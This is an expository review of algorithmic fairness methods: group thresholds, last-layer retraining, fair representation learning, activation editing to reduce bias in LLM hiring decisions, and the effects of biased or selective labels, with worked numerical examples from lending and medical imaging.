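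A failed attempt at retraining is harder to interpret than a successful one, because the held-out records may be too few or may contain the same shortcut as the training data. In *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) varied the minority groups from 5% of the majority's size to equal size, separately for the original training and the retraining. Retraining gave a significant improvement only when the held-out records were better balanced than the original ones. Their measurements didn't support their initial suspicion that the two-stage procedure itself led to a more robust boundary. If an organisation retrains on records with the old imbalance and sees no gain, it has learned little about the representation.

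The final layer also seems to explain much of the success of more elaborate training methods. *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2022) compares ordinary training with group DRO, which gives extra weight to whichever group currently has the highest loss. Group DRO can perform much better at first, but the two methods perform about equally well after the final layer is replaced and trained on balanced data. This suggests that their representations were of similar quality.

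Sometimes the missing information is in an earlier layer of the network. *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations* (Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky, 2024) trained a new classifier on selected features from all of a network's layers and significantly improved accuracy for the worst group on several benchmarks. A hospital with access to a network's internal values could try this before paying for full retraining, but one that receives only scores can try neither method.

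### Which gaps remain in chest X-ray models?

Chest X-ray classifiers have some gaps that a threshold can close and some that it can't. Many of the differences by race and sex look like the first kind. *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (2026) examined 117 models that used one threshold for everyone. The group with the lower false positive rate usually had the lower true positive rate too. For sex, this was so in 102 of the 117 models on one dataset and 87 on another, compared with about 59 expected by chance. Across racial groups, the two rates rose and fell together in 113 models. This pattern would appear if the groups had similar ROC curves and the shared threshold put them at different points along those curves. If a model ranked patients from one group worse, that group would tend to have more false positives, a lower true positive rate, or both.

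Post-processing can close a gap in true positive rates between groups. In *Debiasing Deep Chest X-Ray Classifiers using Intra- and Post-processing Methods*, Marcinkevičs, Ozkan and Vogt (2022) trained networks to detect pneumonia and compared ways to reduce this gap between white and Hispanic patients. Only Hardt and colleagues' equalised odds correction reduced it satisfactorily. Fine-tuning the network to shrink the gap and removing the units that contributed most to it both left it far from zero.

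In a separate test, however, the same correction greatly reduced accuracy when Marcinkevičs and colleagues used hospital records to predict which intensive-care patients would die. Correcting the yes-or-no predictions by age, marital status or insurance brought the true positive rate gap to about one point each time, but balanced accuracy, for which guessing gives 50%, fell from about 76% to 57%. Fine-tuning left gaps of two points or less with balanced accuracy at 75%. Unlike the correction, fine-tuning didn't have to equalise false positive rates, so information lost in rounding the scores can't explain the whole difference.

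Age differences in chest X-ray models are harder to correct with thresholds than racial differences because the models also rank older patients less accurately. In *Improving the Fairness of Chest X-ray Classifiers*, Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues (2022) trained models to identify X-rays with no abnormality. At a shared threshold, an ordinary model cleared a larger share of healthy black patients than healthy white patients, but it also wrongly cleared a larger share of sick black patients. AUC and calibration error did not differ significantly between the two groups, so separate thresholds could plausibly correct much of this gap. For older patients, AUC was much lower in every model the team trained. A hospital could still set a threshold for each age group that clears the same share of healthy people, but it would probably miss disease in a larger share of older patients.

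Different training didn't solve this problem. Zhang and colleagues tried several methods designed to help the worst-served group, and none did better than showing the model equal numbers from each group. Penalising differences in error rates equalised them when the penalty was large, but only by making results worse for everyone. It is unclear from these experiments whether older patients' X-rays contain less of the necessary information or the networks fail to extract it.

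*The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports that, at a shared threshold, the share of sick patients whom a model missed differed by up to 30 percentage points between patients aged 18 to 40 and those aged 80 to 100. Yang, Zhang and colleagues did not set separate thresholds, so this figure combines differences in ranking with differences that thresholds could remove.

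A better representation can improve the ranking for patients overall without making it more equal. Gupta, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Subgroup performance analysis of adaptation strategies for chest X-ray foundation models*, took a large network already trained on X-rays, kept it fixed, and compared three ways of using its internal values to detect eight conditions. These were the AUCs for three of them:

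| Condition | Linear layer on the final summary | Small network on the final summary | Features from four layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 0.791 | 0.812 | 0.855 |
| Pneumothorax | 0.886 | 0.908 | 0.940 |
| Pleural effusion | 0.908 | 0.919 | 0.944 |

The large network stayed the same, so its internal values must already have contained the information behind these improvements. A linear layer on the final summary could not use all of it. The version that drew on four layers also had about 60 times as many adjustable parameters as the small network, so its improvement may not come entirely from the earlier layers.

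Using features from four layers increased the AUC differences between racial groups for pneumonia but reduced them for lung lesions. Gupta and colleagues found no consistent relation between overall performance and equality across the eight conditions. Separate thresholds would not change any of these AUC differences, because AUC does not depend on the threshold. The study used X-rays from one dataset, so the pattern may differ at other hospitals.

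### Language models that give no score

A threshold needs a number that puts people in order, and not every model supplies one. A language model writes by choosing one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and before each choice it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Suppose a bank describes an applicant and asks the model to answer only "yes" or "no" to whether this person will repay. If the tokens for "yes" have a total probability of 0.40 and those for "no" 0.55, the bank can calculate a score:

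$$R = \frac{0.40}{0.40+0.55} \approx 0.42$$

The bank can then set a threshold for each group as it would with any other score. The score doesn't have to be calibrated for this, as long as the bank has past outcomes to measure the true positive rates. But if the service returns only the chosen word, the bank can only correct yes-or-no answers.

If the model chooses its tokens at random according to their probabilities, the bank can sometimes recover a rough score by asking the same question repeatedly. Twelve yeses in 20 answers give a score of 0.6, with a standard error of about 0.11. This costs 20 times as much as asking once, and it doesn't help if the model gives the same answer every time.

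Free text has no such scale. If the model writes a page about an applicant's finances, its token probabilities measure how likely that wording was, not how likely the applicant is to repay. The bank also has no threshold it could lower to make the page slightly more favourable.

The bank could ask for a numerical rating at the end, or train a second model to predict repayment from the page. Either would produce a score and allow separate thresholds on the final decision. But if the page leaves out an applicant's punctual rent payments, a second model given only the page can't use them, and the applicant will rank below others who are no more likely to repay.

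## Does removing group information from the representation work better?

A bank that can change its model can also remove group information from the representation. If the model's internal numbers can't be used to tell whether an applicant is in group a or group b, the final layer can't treat the two groups differently. Researchers call this fair representation learning. *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* (Jones and Glocker, 2025) traces its aim to a 2013 paper by Zemel and others, who wanted to discard whatever identifies a person's group and keep as much other information as possible.

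Some methods use adversarial training, where the adversary tries to predict the group from the representation instead of from the model's predictions. Others penalise differences between the groups' distributions, or edit the internal values of a trained model. Unlike separate thresholds, many of these methods don't need an applicant's group at decision time. But they all need access to the model's internals and, like thresholds, they can't restore information that the model has lost.

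### Independence overall and independence given the outcome

Write H for the representation. Overall independence means that H has the same distribution in every group:

$$P(H=h \mid G=a) = P(H=h \mid G=b) \quad \text{for every } h$$

Same-outcome independence requires this only among people with the same outcome:

$$P(H=h \mid Y=y, G=a) = P(H=h \mid Y=y, G=b) \quad \text{for every } h \text{ and } y$$

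Overall independence implies demographic parity. The final layer and the threshold are the same for everyone, so the chance of a yes depends only on h, and a group's acceptance rate is

$$P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid G=g) = \sum_h P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid H=h)\, P(H=h \mid G=g)$$

The first factor doesn't involve the group, and the second is the same in every group by assumption, so the acceptance rates are equal.

Same-outcome independence implies equalised odds by the same argument, applied separately to people with Y = 1 and people with Y = 0:

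$$P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid Y=y, G=g) = \sum_h P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid H=h)\, P(H=h \mid Y=y, G=g)$$

Equal opportunity is the case y = 1.

A bank can't usefully have both. Let $\mu_g$ be group g's base rate. Under same-outcome independence, the distribution of H in group g is a mixture of one distribution for repayers and one for defaulters, with weights $\mu_g$ and $1-\mu_g$. If the mixtures are also equal across groups, then

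$$(\mu_a-\mu_b)\,\big[P(H=h \mid Y=1) - P(H=h \mid Y=0)\big] = 0$$

When the base rates differ, the bracket must be zero, so repayers and defaulters have the same representation and the model can't tell them apart. *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) proves this as part of a wider study of conflicts between fairness criteria.

### What overall independence costs

Overall independence has a cost even by itself. In each group, the difference between the acceptance rate and the base rate equals the share of wrong yeses minus the share of wrong noes. It can't be larger than the two shares added together, which is the group's error rate, $e_g$. If both groups have the same acceptance rate q, then

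$$e_a + e_b \;\ge\; |q-\mu_a| + |q-\mu_b| \;\ge\; |\mu_a-\mu_b|$$

If two groups have base rates of 50% and 20%, and the representation carries no group information, their error rates must add up to at least 30 percentage points. *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations* (2019) proved a bound of this kind for every method that learns such representations. At least one group must therefore have an error rate of at least half the difference in base rates, here 15%, as *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations* (2019) points out.

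Suppose each group has 100 people and the bank makes as few mistakes as parity allows:

| Share accepted | Errors, base rate 50% | Errors, base rate 20% | True positive rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 30 | 0 | 40% and 100% |
| 35% | 15 | 15 | 70% and 100% |
| 50% | 0 | 30 | 100% and 100% |

In the last row, equal opportunity also holds, but 30 of the 80 unqualified people in the second group get a yes, compared with none of the 50 in the first. In the other rows, qualified people in the group with the higher base rate get a yes less often than qualified people in the other group.

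The bound rules out perfect prediction, but it does little to constrain a model that already makes many mistakes. The lender with two groups of 1,000 has base rates of 62% and 42%, so under demographic parity the two groups' error rates must add up to at least 20 percentage points. With a threshold of 0.7 for everyone, they already add up to 52 points.

### Seven tests of both kinds of independence

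*Is Invariance All You Need for Algorithmic Fairness?* (Parikh, Petersen and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches on five tabular datasets and two chest X-ray tasks. The tabular datasets were Adult, a Dutch census, crime in American communities, credit card defaults in Taiwan, and COMPAS. The X-ray tasks were to detect edema (fluid in the lungs) and cardiomegaly (an enlarged heart), with sex as the group attribute.

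They compared ordinary models with fair normalising flows, which learn a transformation that makes the groups' distributions match. They did 1,800 training runs on the tabular data and 60 on the X-rays. In the main comparison, they widened the difference in base rates by removing half of the positive cases from the group with the lower rate. On Adult, where the positive outcome is an income above $50,000, this left base rates of 6% for women and 31% for men in the training data.

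To see how much group information remained, Parikh and colleagues trained separate models, known as probes, to predict the group from the representation. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance. On Adult, the best probe had an AUC of 0.93 for the ordinary model and 0.58 after training for overall independence.

In this table, each cell lists the ordinary model first, then overall independence, then same-outcome independence:

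| Task | AUC for the outcome | Equalised odds gap |
|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.89, 0.79, 0.86 | 0.28, 0.40, 0.08 |
| Dutch census | 0.90, 0.71, 0.89 | 0.05, 0.31, 0.03 |
| Communities and crime | 0.85, 0.67, 0.85 | 0.20, 0.28, 0.28 |
| Taiwan credit | 0.75, 0.68, 0.75 | 0.08, 0.14, 0.01 |
| COMPAS | 0.71, 0.64, 0.69 | 0.15, 0.11, 0.04 |
| Edema | 0.84, 0.83, 0.83 | 0.10, 0.05, 0.02 |
| Cardiomegaly | 0.85, 0.84, 0.84 | 0.09, 0.05, 0.01 |

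Overall independence brought the groups' acceptance rates to within five points of each other on every task, as the proof predicts. But it widened the equalised odds gap on four of the five tables and made the models much worse at ranking people. The probes on the Dutch data suggest this happened because the method had to make people from different groups with the same outcome look different in order to make groups with different base rates look alike overall. The best probe's AUC fell from 0.77 to 0.52 across the whole population but rose slightly, from 0.77 to 0.79, among people with the same outcome.

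Same-outcome independence narrowed the gap on six of the seven tasks and lowered the AUC by at most 0.03. On the seventh, the crime data, the gap grew from 0.20 to 0.28. That dataset has only 1,994 records, with fewer than 80 in one of the relevant subgroups, and the gap varied widely between runs, so the increase may be noise.

The Adult result is less certain than it looks. Parikh and colleagues chose each model's threshold to maximise the true positive rate minus the false positive rate. With a threshold of 0.5, the ordinary model's gap was 0.39, and both kinds of independence reduced it to 0.06. Overall independence reduced the gap partly because the model then predicted few high incomes for anyone. An appendix also lists individual runs of same-outcome independence on Adult with gaps of 0.41 to 0.48, which is inconsistent with the average of 0.08. Group was much easier to recover from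 the representation in those runs, so they may come from a weaker setting, but Parikh and colleagues don't explain the discrepancy.

Overall independence helped on COMPAS and the X-rays, and on the X-rays enforcing it at medium strength worked better than at full strength. For edema, the gap fell from 0.10 to 0.02 at medium strength and rose to 0.05 at full strength. Cardiomegaly followed the same pattern, with gaps of 0.09, 0.01 and 0.05. The ordinary networks probably relied too much on sex, and full strength overcorrected.

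### Damage to the scores

Unlike separate thresholds, both kinds of independence change the scores. On Adult, the ordinary model's average error in predicted probability differed by only 2 percentage points between women and men. Overall independence raised the difference to 23 points, because the model overestimated women's chance of a high income by an average of 11.6 points and underestimated men's by 11.2. Same-outcome independence raised it to 15 points. The result of Kleinberg and others implies that some of this increase is unavoidable when base rates differ.

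Same-outcome independence can also hide real differences between people who share an outcome. If the sick men in a dataset tend to have more advanced disease than the sick women, the method still has to give both groups the same distribution of representations. The same representation then corresponds to a different severity in each sex, which would mislead a doctor who used the score to decide whom to treat first.

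Equalised odds doesn't require any of this, because it constrains only the decisions. On the Dutch data, Parikh and colleagues also tried aligning just the final score among people with the same outcome, which left a gap of 0.02 with an AUC of 0.88. Aligning the whole representation gained almost nothing over this, leaving a gap of 0.03 with an AUC of 0.89. They didn't test separate thresholds, but they suggest adjusting thresholds when an organisation has no other reason to align the representation.

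### Group information is hard to remove

A developer may also believe that a representation is free of group information when it isn't. Parikh and colleagues tried 51 configurations of removal methods on the edema task, where a probe could recover sex from the ordinary network with an AUC of 0.96. After one method, linear probes performed close to chance, but non-linear ones still reached 0.83 to 0.91. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (Saillenfest and Lemberger, 2025) presents LEOPARD, a method designed to prevent this kind of leak, and reports state-of-the-art results on standard text benchmarks. In Parikh and colleagues' X-ray test, probes could still recover sex after LEOPARD with an AUC of 0.83 to 0.88. Another method, Obliviator, brought the probes down to chance, but the AUC for edema fell from 0.84 to about 0.75. Parikh and colleagues ran each configuration only once, so these figures don't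 show what the methods can do in general.

A model can also have a small fairness gap while its representation still encodes group information. Adversarial training left an equalised odds gap of only 0.03 on edema, but a probe could still recover sex with an AUC of 0.95. Parikh and colleagues suspect that some benefits reported for removing group information came from methods that didn't fully remove it.

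### Splitting and steering embeddings

Some recent methods separate group information from the rest of the representation instead of trying to erase it. *FAIRSPLIT* (Shkabrii, Beer and colleagues, 2026) divides a network's embedding, or representation, into a fair part and a sensitive part, and the final layer receives only the fair part. A dimension goes into the fair part if it varies less among people with the same outcome than among people in the same group. During training, a penalty pushes group information out of the fair part and into the sensitive one.

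On Adult, seven other methods brought the acceptance rates of women and men closer together but widened the true positive rate gap from 9.3 points to between 22 and 34. FairSplit cut the difference in acceptance rates from 19.4 points to 1.0 without widening the true positive rate gap, which was 8.2 points. Given the variation between runs, that is not a clear improvement on 9.3. Average precision, a measure of ranking, fell from 76.7% to 72.9%.

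The benefit was larger on CelebA, where the task was to predict whether annotators had labelled a face as attractive. The true positive rate gap between women and men fell from 36.8 points to 2.6, and three of the rival methods came close. The base rates differed by 40 points, but the ordinary network's acceptance rates differed by 53, so it exaggerated a difference that was already in the labels. Removing group information can correct an exaggeration like this, but going further reduces accuracy. In a controlled test, FairSplit's loss in average precision rose from 0.9 to 6.7 points as Shkabrii and colleagues increased the difference in base rates from 5 to 45 points.

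Equal opportunity can also be the direct target. Sharma, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2025), in *On Optimal Steering to Achieve Exact Fairness*, look for the smallest change to the data after which the most accurate classifier already satisfies it, so that nobody has to trade accuracy for fairness. If a single feature follows a bell curve within each group and outcome, this requires the following:

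- **Separation:** The averages for qualified and unqualified people are equally far apart in both groups, measured against the spread of the feature.
- **Spread:** The ratio of the two outcomes' spreads is the same in both groups.
- **Base rates:** The groups have the same base rate, which reweighting the records can achieve.

The groups may still differ, since one group's whole distribution can lie higher than the other's. Sharma and colleagues tested a version of this approach on a classifier that predicts a person's profession from a short biography. They shifted and rescaled the biographies' embeddings from Llama 2, a language model. The true positive rate gap between women and men shrank for every profession, and accuracy stayed at about 77% to 79%. An earlier method that matched the groups' averages and spreads directly did about as well for many professions.

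### Hiring decisions by language models

The best evidence for changing a model's internal representations comes from language models that screen job applicants. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) gave models real résumés, varied only the candidate's name to suggest a race and gender, and asked whether to offer an interview. Every prompt included one of four instructions against bias.

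With a simple prompt, these instructions worked, and the differences in interview rates were close to zero. Larger differences appeared when the prompt also included the employer's name, location and description of its culture from its careers page. For the open model Mistral Small, the racial difference grew from 2 points to 11, in favour of black candidates. For GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, it was 6 to 9 points in the same direction. Asking the commercial models to reason before answering removed the difference, but an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates brought it back. A threshold set for one version of the prompt could therefore be wrong for another.

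Karvonen and Marks examined 63 résumés for which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the candidate's race or gender, and found no mention of either in the model's written reasoning.

They then edited the internal values of four open models. For each attribute, they compared a model's average internal values for the two groups on a separate set of artificial prompts. The difference gives a direction, u, and the midpoint between the groups along that direction is b. At every layer and every token, they replaced the internal values v with

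$$v' = v - (v \cdot u - b)\,u$$

If one group averages 4 along this direction and the other 10, the edit puts every candidate at 7. It leaves everything at right angles to u unchanged and doesn't require knowing the candidate's group.

The edit reduced the differences to below 2.5 points in every setting, and usually to below one. It also worked when the résumé gave no name but mentioned an alumni group at a historically black college, even though the direction came from prompts that stated or implied race in other ways. Scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell by 0.1 points for Mistral Small and by 3.7 for the most affected model, Gemma-3 12B.

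These experiments have no recorded outcomes, so they can't measure true positive rates. But the paired résumés are identical apart from the cue to the candidate's group, so the two groups are equally qualified and the error bound implies no loss of accuracy. Karvonen and Marks left out detailed job descriptions and tested only two races and two genders.

Later studies also found prompts unreliable. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) tested five models in a Japanese setting, and an instruction to disregard name and gender failed in all of them. Neither of the two prompts in *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) was effective. Removing names isn't enough either. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026) found that 18 models could infer ethnicity from the languages on an anonymised résumé and gender from the hobbies. It also found that asking for a rationale made the bias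 worse in some models.

Researchers agree less on how well an internal edit carries over to new settings. In *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions* (2025), edits reduced the bias of Gemma, Google's open model, by 37% to 57%, but a seemingly harmless change to the prompt template could alter how the model represented race. The bias also changes between models. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) audited 14 models and found that OpenAI's models favoured white candidates by 2.1 points in 2023 and black candidates by 0.6 points in 2024, and showed no racial gap in 2026. An employer would have to repeat the test, and perhaps the edit, with each new model.

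### When encoded group information is a fault

Jones and Glocker prove that removing group information can't be both effective and harmless if future cases resemble the training data. A well-trained model encodes features of the group only if they help to predict the outcome beyond what the other features show. Those features will also help with similar future cases, so removing them loses useful information. If the model never encoded them, removal has no effect. The proof assumes unlimited data and ideal training, but it may explain why benchmarks of this kind have found no consistent improvement over ordinary training.

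Encoded group information is therefore a fault when the model relies on a link that is irrelevant to the outcome or won't hold where the model is used. A candidate's name is the clearest example, since it adds nothing to an otherwise identical résumé. An association between race and disease could also be a fault if it reflects how one hospital recruited its patients and the model will be used elsewhere. These links can't be identified from the data alone, so someone who knows how the records were produced has to judge.

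Accurate prediction requires group information when the outcome depends on the group, or on features that differ between groups. A model that predicts breast cancer would be much worse if its representation had to look the same for women and men. Income helps a lender predict repayment but may also reveal something about an applicant's group.

Finding group information inside a model doesn't show that the model uses it. In *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, Tripathy and Buckmann (2026) report that language models approved mortgages equally often for applicants with names associated with black and white Americans, even though the difference between the models' internal representations of the two groups grew from layer to layer. When they amplified that difference and added it back at sensitive layers, many decisions flipped. So a lender with equal approval rates today could still see a gap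 after someone rewrites the prompt or retrains part of the model.

Where labels are available, a developer can remove some of the group information and check whether the model's predictions get worse. The ordinary X-ray networks in Parikh and colleagues' study revealed a patient's sex almost perfectly, and removing much of that information lowered the AUC for disease by only 0.01, so most of it was unnecessary for predicting disease. On the Dutch census, forcing overall independence lowered the AUC from 0.90 to 0.71, so the method had also removed much of what the model needed to predict the outcome.

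## What happens when the recorded outcome is biased or the population changes?

Suppose a group has 400 qualified people, but the records mark only 300 of them as qualified. A bank accepts 240 of those 300 and 20 of the other 100. The recorded true positive rate is 240 out of 300, or 80%, but the real rate is 260 out of 400, or 65%. If another group has accurate records and a true positive rate of 80%, an audit based on the records will show equal opportunity despite a real gap of 15 percentage points.

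The size of the error depends on which people the records miss. If ν is the share of qualified people whom the records mark as unqualified, then

$$\text{real rate} = (1-\nu) \times \text{rate among those marked qualified} + \nu \times \text{rate among those missed}$$

Here ν is 25%, and the two rates are 80% and 20%. If the records had missed 100 people at random, the bank would have accepted about 80% of them too, and the recorded rate would have been right. Sharma and Deshpande (2023) prove this for random errors of this kind in *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?* Marking unqualified people as qualified distorts the rate even when the errors are random, because the recorded rate then mixes the true and false positive rates. If 10% of the people marked as qualified are not, and the real true and false positive rates are 80% and 30%, the recorded true positive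 rate is 75%.

No threshold can correct these label errors by itself. The group's records look exactly like those of a group with 300 qualified people and no errors, so someone has to find out how the labels were assigned.

### A proxy for the outcome

Many labels record something that is easier to measure than the outcome of interest, as when a college counts finishing on time as success. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, studied a commercial model that American health systems use to choose patients for an extra-care programme. The programme is for people with complex health needs, but the model, which does not use race, predicts the cost of a patient's care. Costs are easy to get from insurance claims, and sicker patients usually cost more.

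The researchers compared the scores of 6,079 black and 43,539 white patients with their later costs and their health. The scores predicted cost about equally well for both groups. At the median score, care cost $5,147 for black patients and $4,995 for white patients. But at the 97th percentile, where enrolment was automatic, black patients averaged 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients averaged 3.8. Among patients with the same number of conditions, care cost $1,801 less per year for black patients than for white patients, probably because black patients faced more barriers to getting care and doctors treated them differently.

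Equalising true positive rates for high-cost patients would not have solved this, because a sick patient who can't get to a clinic may not become a high-cost patient. With data on health, separate thresholds might have helped. In a simulation, Obermeyer and colleagues replaced healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally healthy. This is much like raising the threshold for white patients and lowering it for black patients, and it increased the share of automatically enrolled patients who were black from 17.7% to 46.5%.

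A different label can also improve the ranking within each group. The researchers trained three models on the same kind of data and looked at the 3% of patients with the highest scores:

| The model predicts | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
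| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Any of the three would have seemed reasonable by ordinary measures of accuracy. The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found that black patients had 48,772 more chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. Predicting a mixture of health and cost reduced this excess by 84%, to 7,758.

### Outcomes known only for accepted people

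A bank finds out whether people repay only if it lends to them. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) point out in *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* that if a bank measures its true positive rates only on the people it accepts, the gap between groups is always zero. Everyone in that sample got a loan, so the rate is 100% in every group.

Using old loans to set thresholds for a new rule can also go wrong. Suppose the lender with two groups of 1,000 used to accept people in group 1 with scores of 0.5 or higher, but people in group 2 only from 0.7. It now sets thresholds by the method of Hardt and colleagues, using its past borrowers:

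| | Repayers in the records | Repayers the new rule accepts | Recorded rate | Real rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1: all from 0.7 | 580 | 480 | 82.8% | 77.4% |
| Group 2: all at 0.9, 72% at 0.7 | 230 | 190 | 82.8% | 45.3% |

With a threshold of 0.7 for everyone, the real gap is 22.7 points. But in the old records, that rule seems to favour group 2, because all 230 of its recorded repayers pass. The correction makes the rule stricter for group 2, so the real gap grows to 32 points. The scores are calibrated throughout, so the problem lies only in the choice of thresholds.

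Kallus and Zhou (2018), in *Residual Unfairness in Fair Machine Learning from Prejudiced Data*, give conditions under which this must happen. Roughly, if past decisions gave one group less benefit of the doubt, thresholds that equalise the recorded rates will disadvantage that group again. They illustrate this with New York's stop-and-frisk records, using a model that predicts whether a search would find no weapon. Among people the police had stopped, the model targeted 11% of innocent people in every racial group when each group had a separate threshold. Kallus and Zhou estimate that in the city's whole population it would target 11% of innocent white people, 14% of innocent black people and 20% of innocent white Hispanic people. This estimate assumes that people of the same race in the same precinct have similar records whether or not the police stop them, which is doubtful because the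 records include officers' reasons for suspicion.

Their remedy is to give more weight to the kinds of people who are under-represented in the records. If a bank accepted one in four applicants of some type, each of those loans counts four times. This works only if past decisions depended on recorded information and every type of applicant had some chance of acceptance. The lender in the table never accepted applicants in group 2 with a score of 0.5, so it has none of their loans to reweight. It could lend to a few of these applicants at random, or use predicted probabilities in place of the missing outcomes, as Chzhen and colleagues do.

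Predictions bring their own errors. A formula that Valdrighi and colleagues derive amounts to

$$\text{apparent rate} = \text{real rate} \times \frac{\text{real number of repayers}}{\text{assumed number of repayers}}$$

At a threshold of 0.7, the lender refuses 190 repayers in group 2. If it assumes it refused only 100, it will calculate the group's true positive rate as 69.7% instead of 54.8%.

Courts and hospitals observe outcomes for only some people. A court can't observe whether the people it keeps in jail would have reoffended, so accuracy measured on released defendants may be too high, according to *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026). Doctors confirm a disease only in the patients they choose to test. Researchers have studied this "verification bias" since at least 1983, according to *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026).

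### When equal opportunity corrects biased labels

Some labels are human judgements. A model trained on a hiring manager's past ratings of résumés may learn the manager's prejudices too. *Recovering from Biased Data* (Blum and Stangl, 2019) shows that an equal opportunity constraint can sometimes undo this kind of bias, even though the constraint uses the biased labels.

Suppose there are 1,500 people in group a and 500 in group b. In each group, the best possible classifier accepts half. Of the people it accepts, 80% are qualified, as are 20% of those it refuses. The records then mark a random half of group b's qualified people as unqualified:

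| | Group a, should accept | Group a, should refuse | Group b, should accept | Group b, should refuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 750 | 750 | 250 | 250 |
| Qualified | 600 | 150 | 200 | 50 |
| Recorded as qualified | 600 | 150 | 100 | 25 |

A model that learns from these records gives the best candidates in group b a score of 0.4. With a threshold of 0.5, it refuses the whole group, which avoids 50 apparent mistakes. But equal opportunity would then require it to refuse all of group a as well, which adds 450 mistakes. The solution that satisfies the constraint with the fewest apparent mistakes keeps group a's threshold at 0.5 and lowers group b's to somewhere between 0.1 and 0.4. This accepts exactly the people whom the best classifier would accept. The recorded true positive rate is 80% in both groups, because random mislabelling leaves it unchanged.

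Blum and Stangl also allow people in group b to be missing from the records. Let r be group b's share of the population, η the best classifier's error rate, and ν the share of group b's qualified people whom the records mislabel. Let $\beta_1$ and $\beta_0$ be the shares of its qualified and unqualified people who appear in the records at all. The constraint recovers the best classifier if

$$(1-r)(1-2\eta) + r\big[(1-\eta)\beta_1(1-2\nu) - \eta\beta_0\big] > 0$$

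$$(1-r)(1-2\eta) + r\big[(1-\eta)\beta_0 - \eta\beta_1(1-2\nu)\big] > 0$$

In the example, the left-hand sides of the two conditions are 0.40 and 0.65. Both conditions hold, however many labels are wrong, if group b makes up no more than a quarter of the population, the error rate is below one third, and some of group b's qualified people keep the correct label. Sharma and Deshpande prove that in this model the constraint fails whenever either condition fails.

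The other assumptions are harder to satisfy. The two groups must have the same real base rate, and the best classifier must make mistakes at the same rate in both. Its mistakes must not depend on people's features, although Sharma and Deshpande relax this. The mislabelling must be random among group b's qualified people, and the data must be unlimited. In the case of the 400 people, the errors were not random, since the records mostly missed people whom the bank also refused. Medical costs probably have the same fault, because a patient who rarely sees a doctor has both lower costs and fewer diagnoses for a model to use.

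Equalised odds rules out the best classifier here because its recorded false positive rate is 40% in group b and 20% in group a. The rate is higher in group b because mislabelled people in that group are counted as false positives.

Mislabelling does not always harm a model much, even without a constraint. Jones and Glocker randomly marked a quarter of the sick patients in one group as healthy and trained networks on several kinds of medical image. When a patient's group was hard to identify from the images, accuracy did not fall significantly, apparently because the networks learned the correct pattern from the other group. The harm grew as the group became easier to identify.

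### Two explanations for the same statistics

Even if every label is correct, no one can tell from scores, groups and outcomes alone whether a score profiles people by a proxy for their group or depends only on wealth or income. Hardt and colleagues prove this with a numerical construction.

In the profiling case, 88% of people in group +1 repay and 12% in group −1. The bank sees a financial record, F, which equals the outcome plus random noise, and the language a person speaks at home, which reveals their group. The most accurate score uses both:

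$$R = F + G$$

In the income case, repayment depends on income, I, and on nothing else:

$$P(Y=1 \mid I) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-2I}}, \qquad R = I$$

Incomes are higher in group +1. Hardt and colleagues choose their distribution so that every combination of score, group and outcome is exactly as common as in the profiling case.

Two people with a score of 1, one from each group, both have an 88% chance of repaying. In the profiling case, the person from group +1 has a financial record of 0 and the person from group −1 has a record of 2, so the second needed a much better record to get the same score. In the income case, the two people have the same income.

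The correction for equalised odds is also the same in both cases. It subtracts G from the score, which is equivalent to setting group +1's threshold two points higher than group −1's. In the profiling case, this leaves only the financial record, so the bank no longer uses the language spoken at home. In the income case, it requires group +1 to have higher incomes than group −1 for the same loan. Someone might reasonably approve of the correction in one case and object to it in the other.

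The bank may be unable to tell which case applies even if it can see the features. A dataset could contain the financial record, home language and income, with I = F + G for everyone, and both explanations would still fit. To choose between them, the bank has to know something about what causes people to repay. Jones and Glocker make a similar argument about datasets in general and conclude that every measure of bias depends on causal assumptions. Hardt and colleagues accept this limit. They treat a gap as a reason to investigate, but they don't regard a gap or its absence as proof.

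### When base rates change

Thresholds can also fail if the population has changed since the bank set them. *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* showed that a change in base rates doesn't affect true positive rates if features keep the same distribution among people with the same group and outcome.

Suppose the lender with two groups of 1,000 uses a threshold of 0.5 for group 2, and the group's base rate falls from 42% to 30%:

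| Group 2 | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| True positive rate | 78.6% | 78.6% |
| False positive rate | 29.3% | 29.3% |
| Share accepted | 50% | 44.1% |
| Defaults among people accepted | 34% | 46.5% |
| Expected profit | $30,000 | −$28,800 |

Equal opportunity still holds, but the lender now loses money on the group. The scores are also out of date, since people with a score of 0.5 now repay only 37% of the time. Demographic parity and equal precision generally don't hold after such a change. Parikh and colleagues show a similar difference between two kinds of representation, with same-outcome independence still holding when base rates change, but not overall independence.

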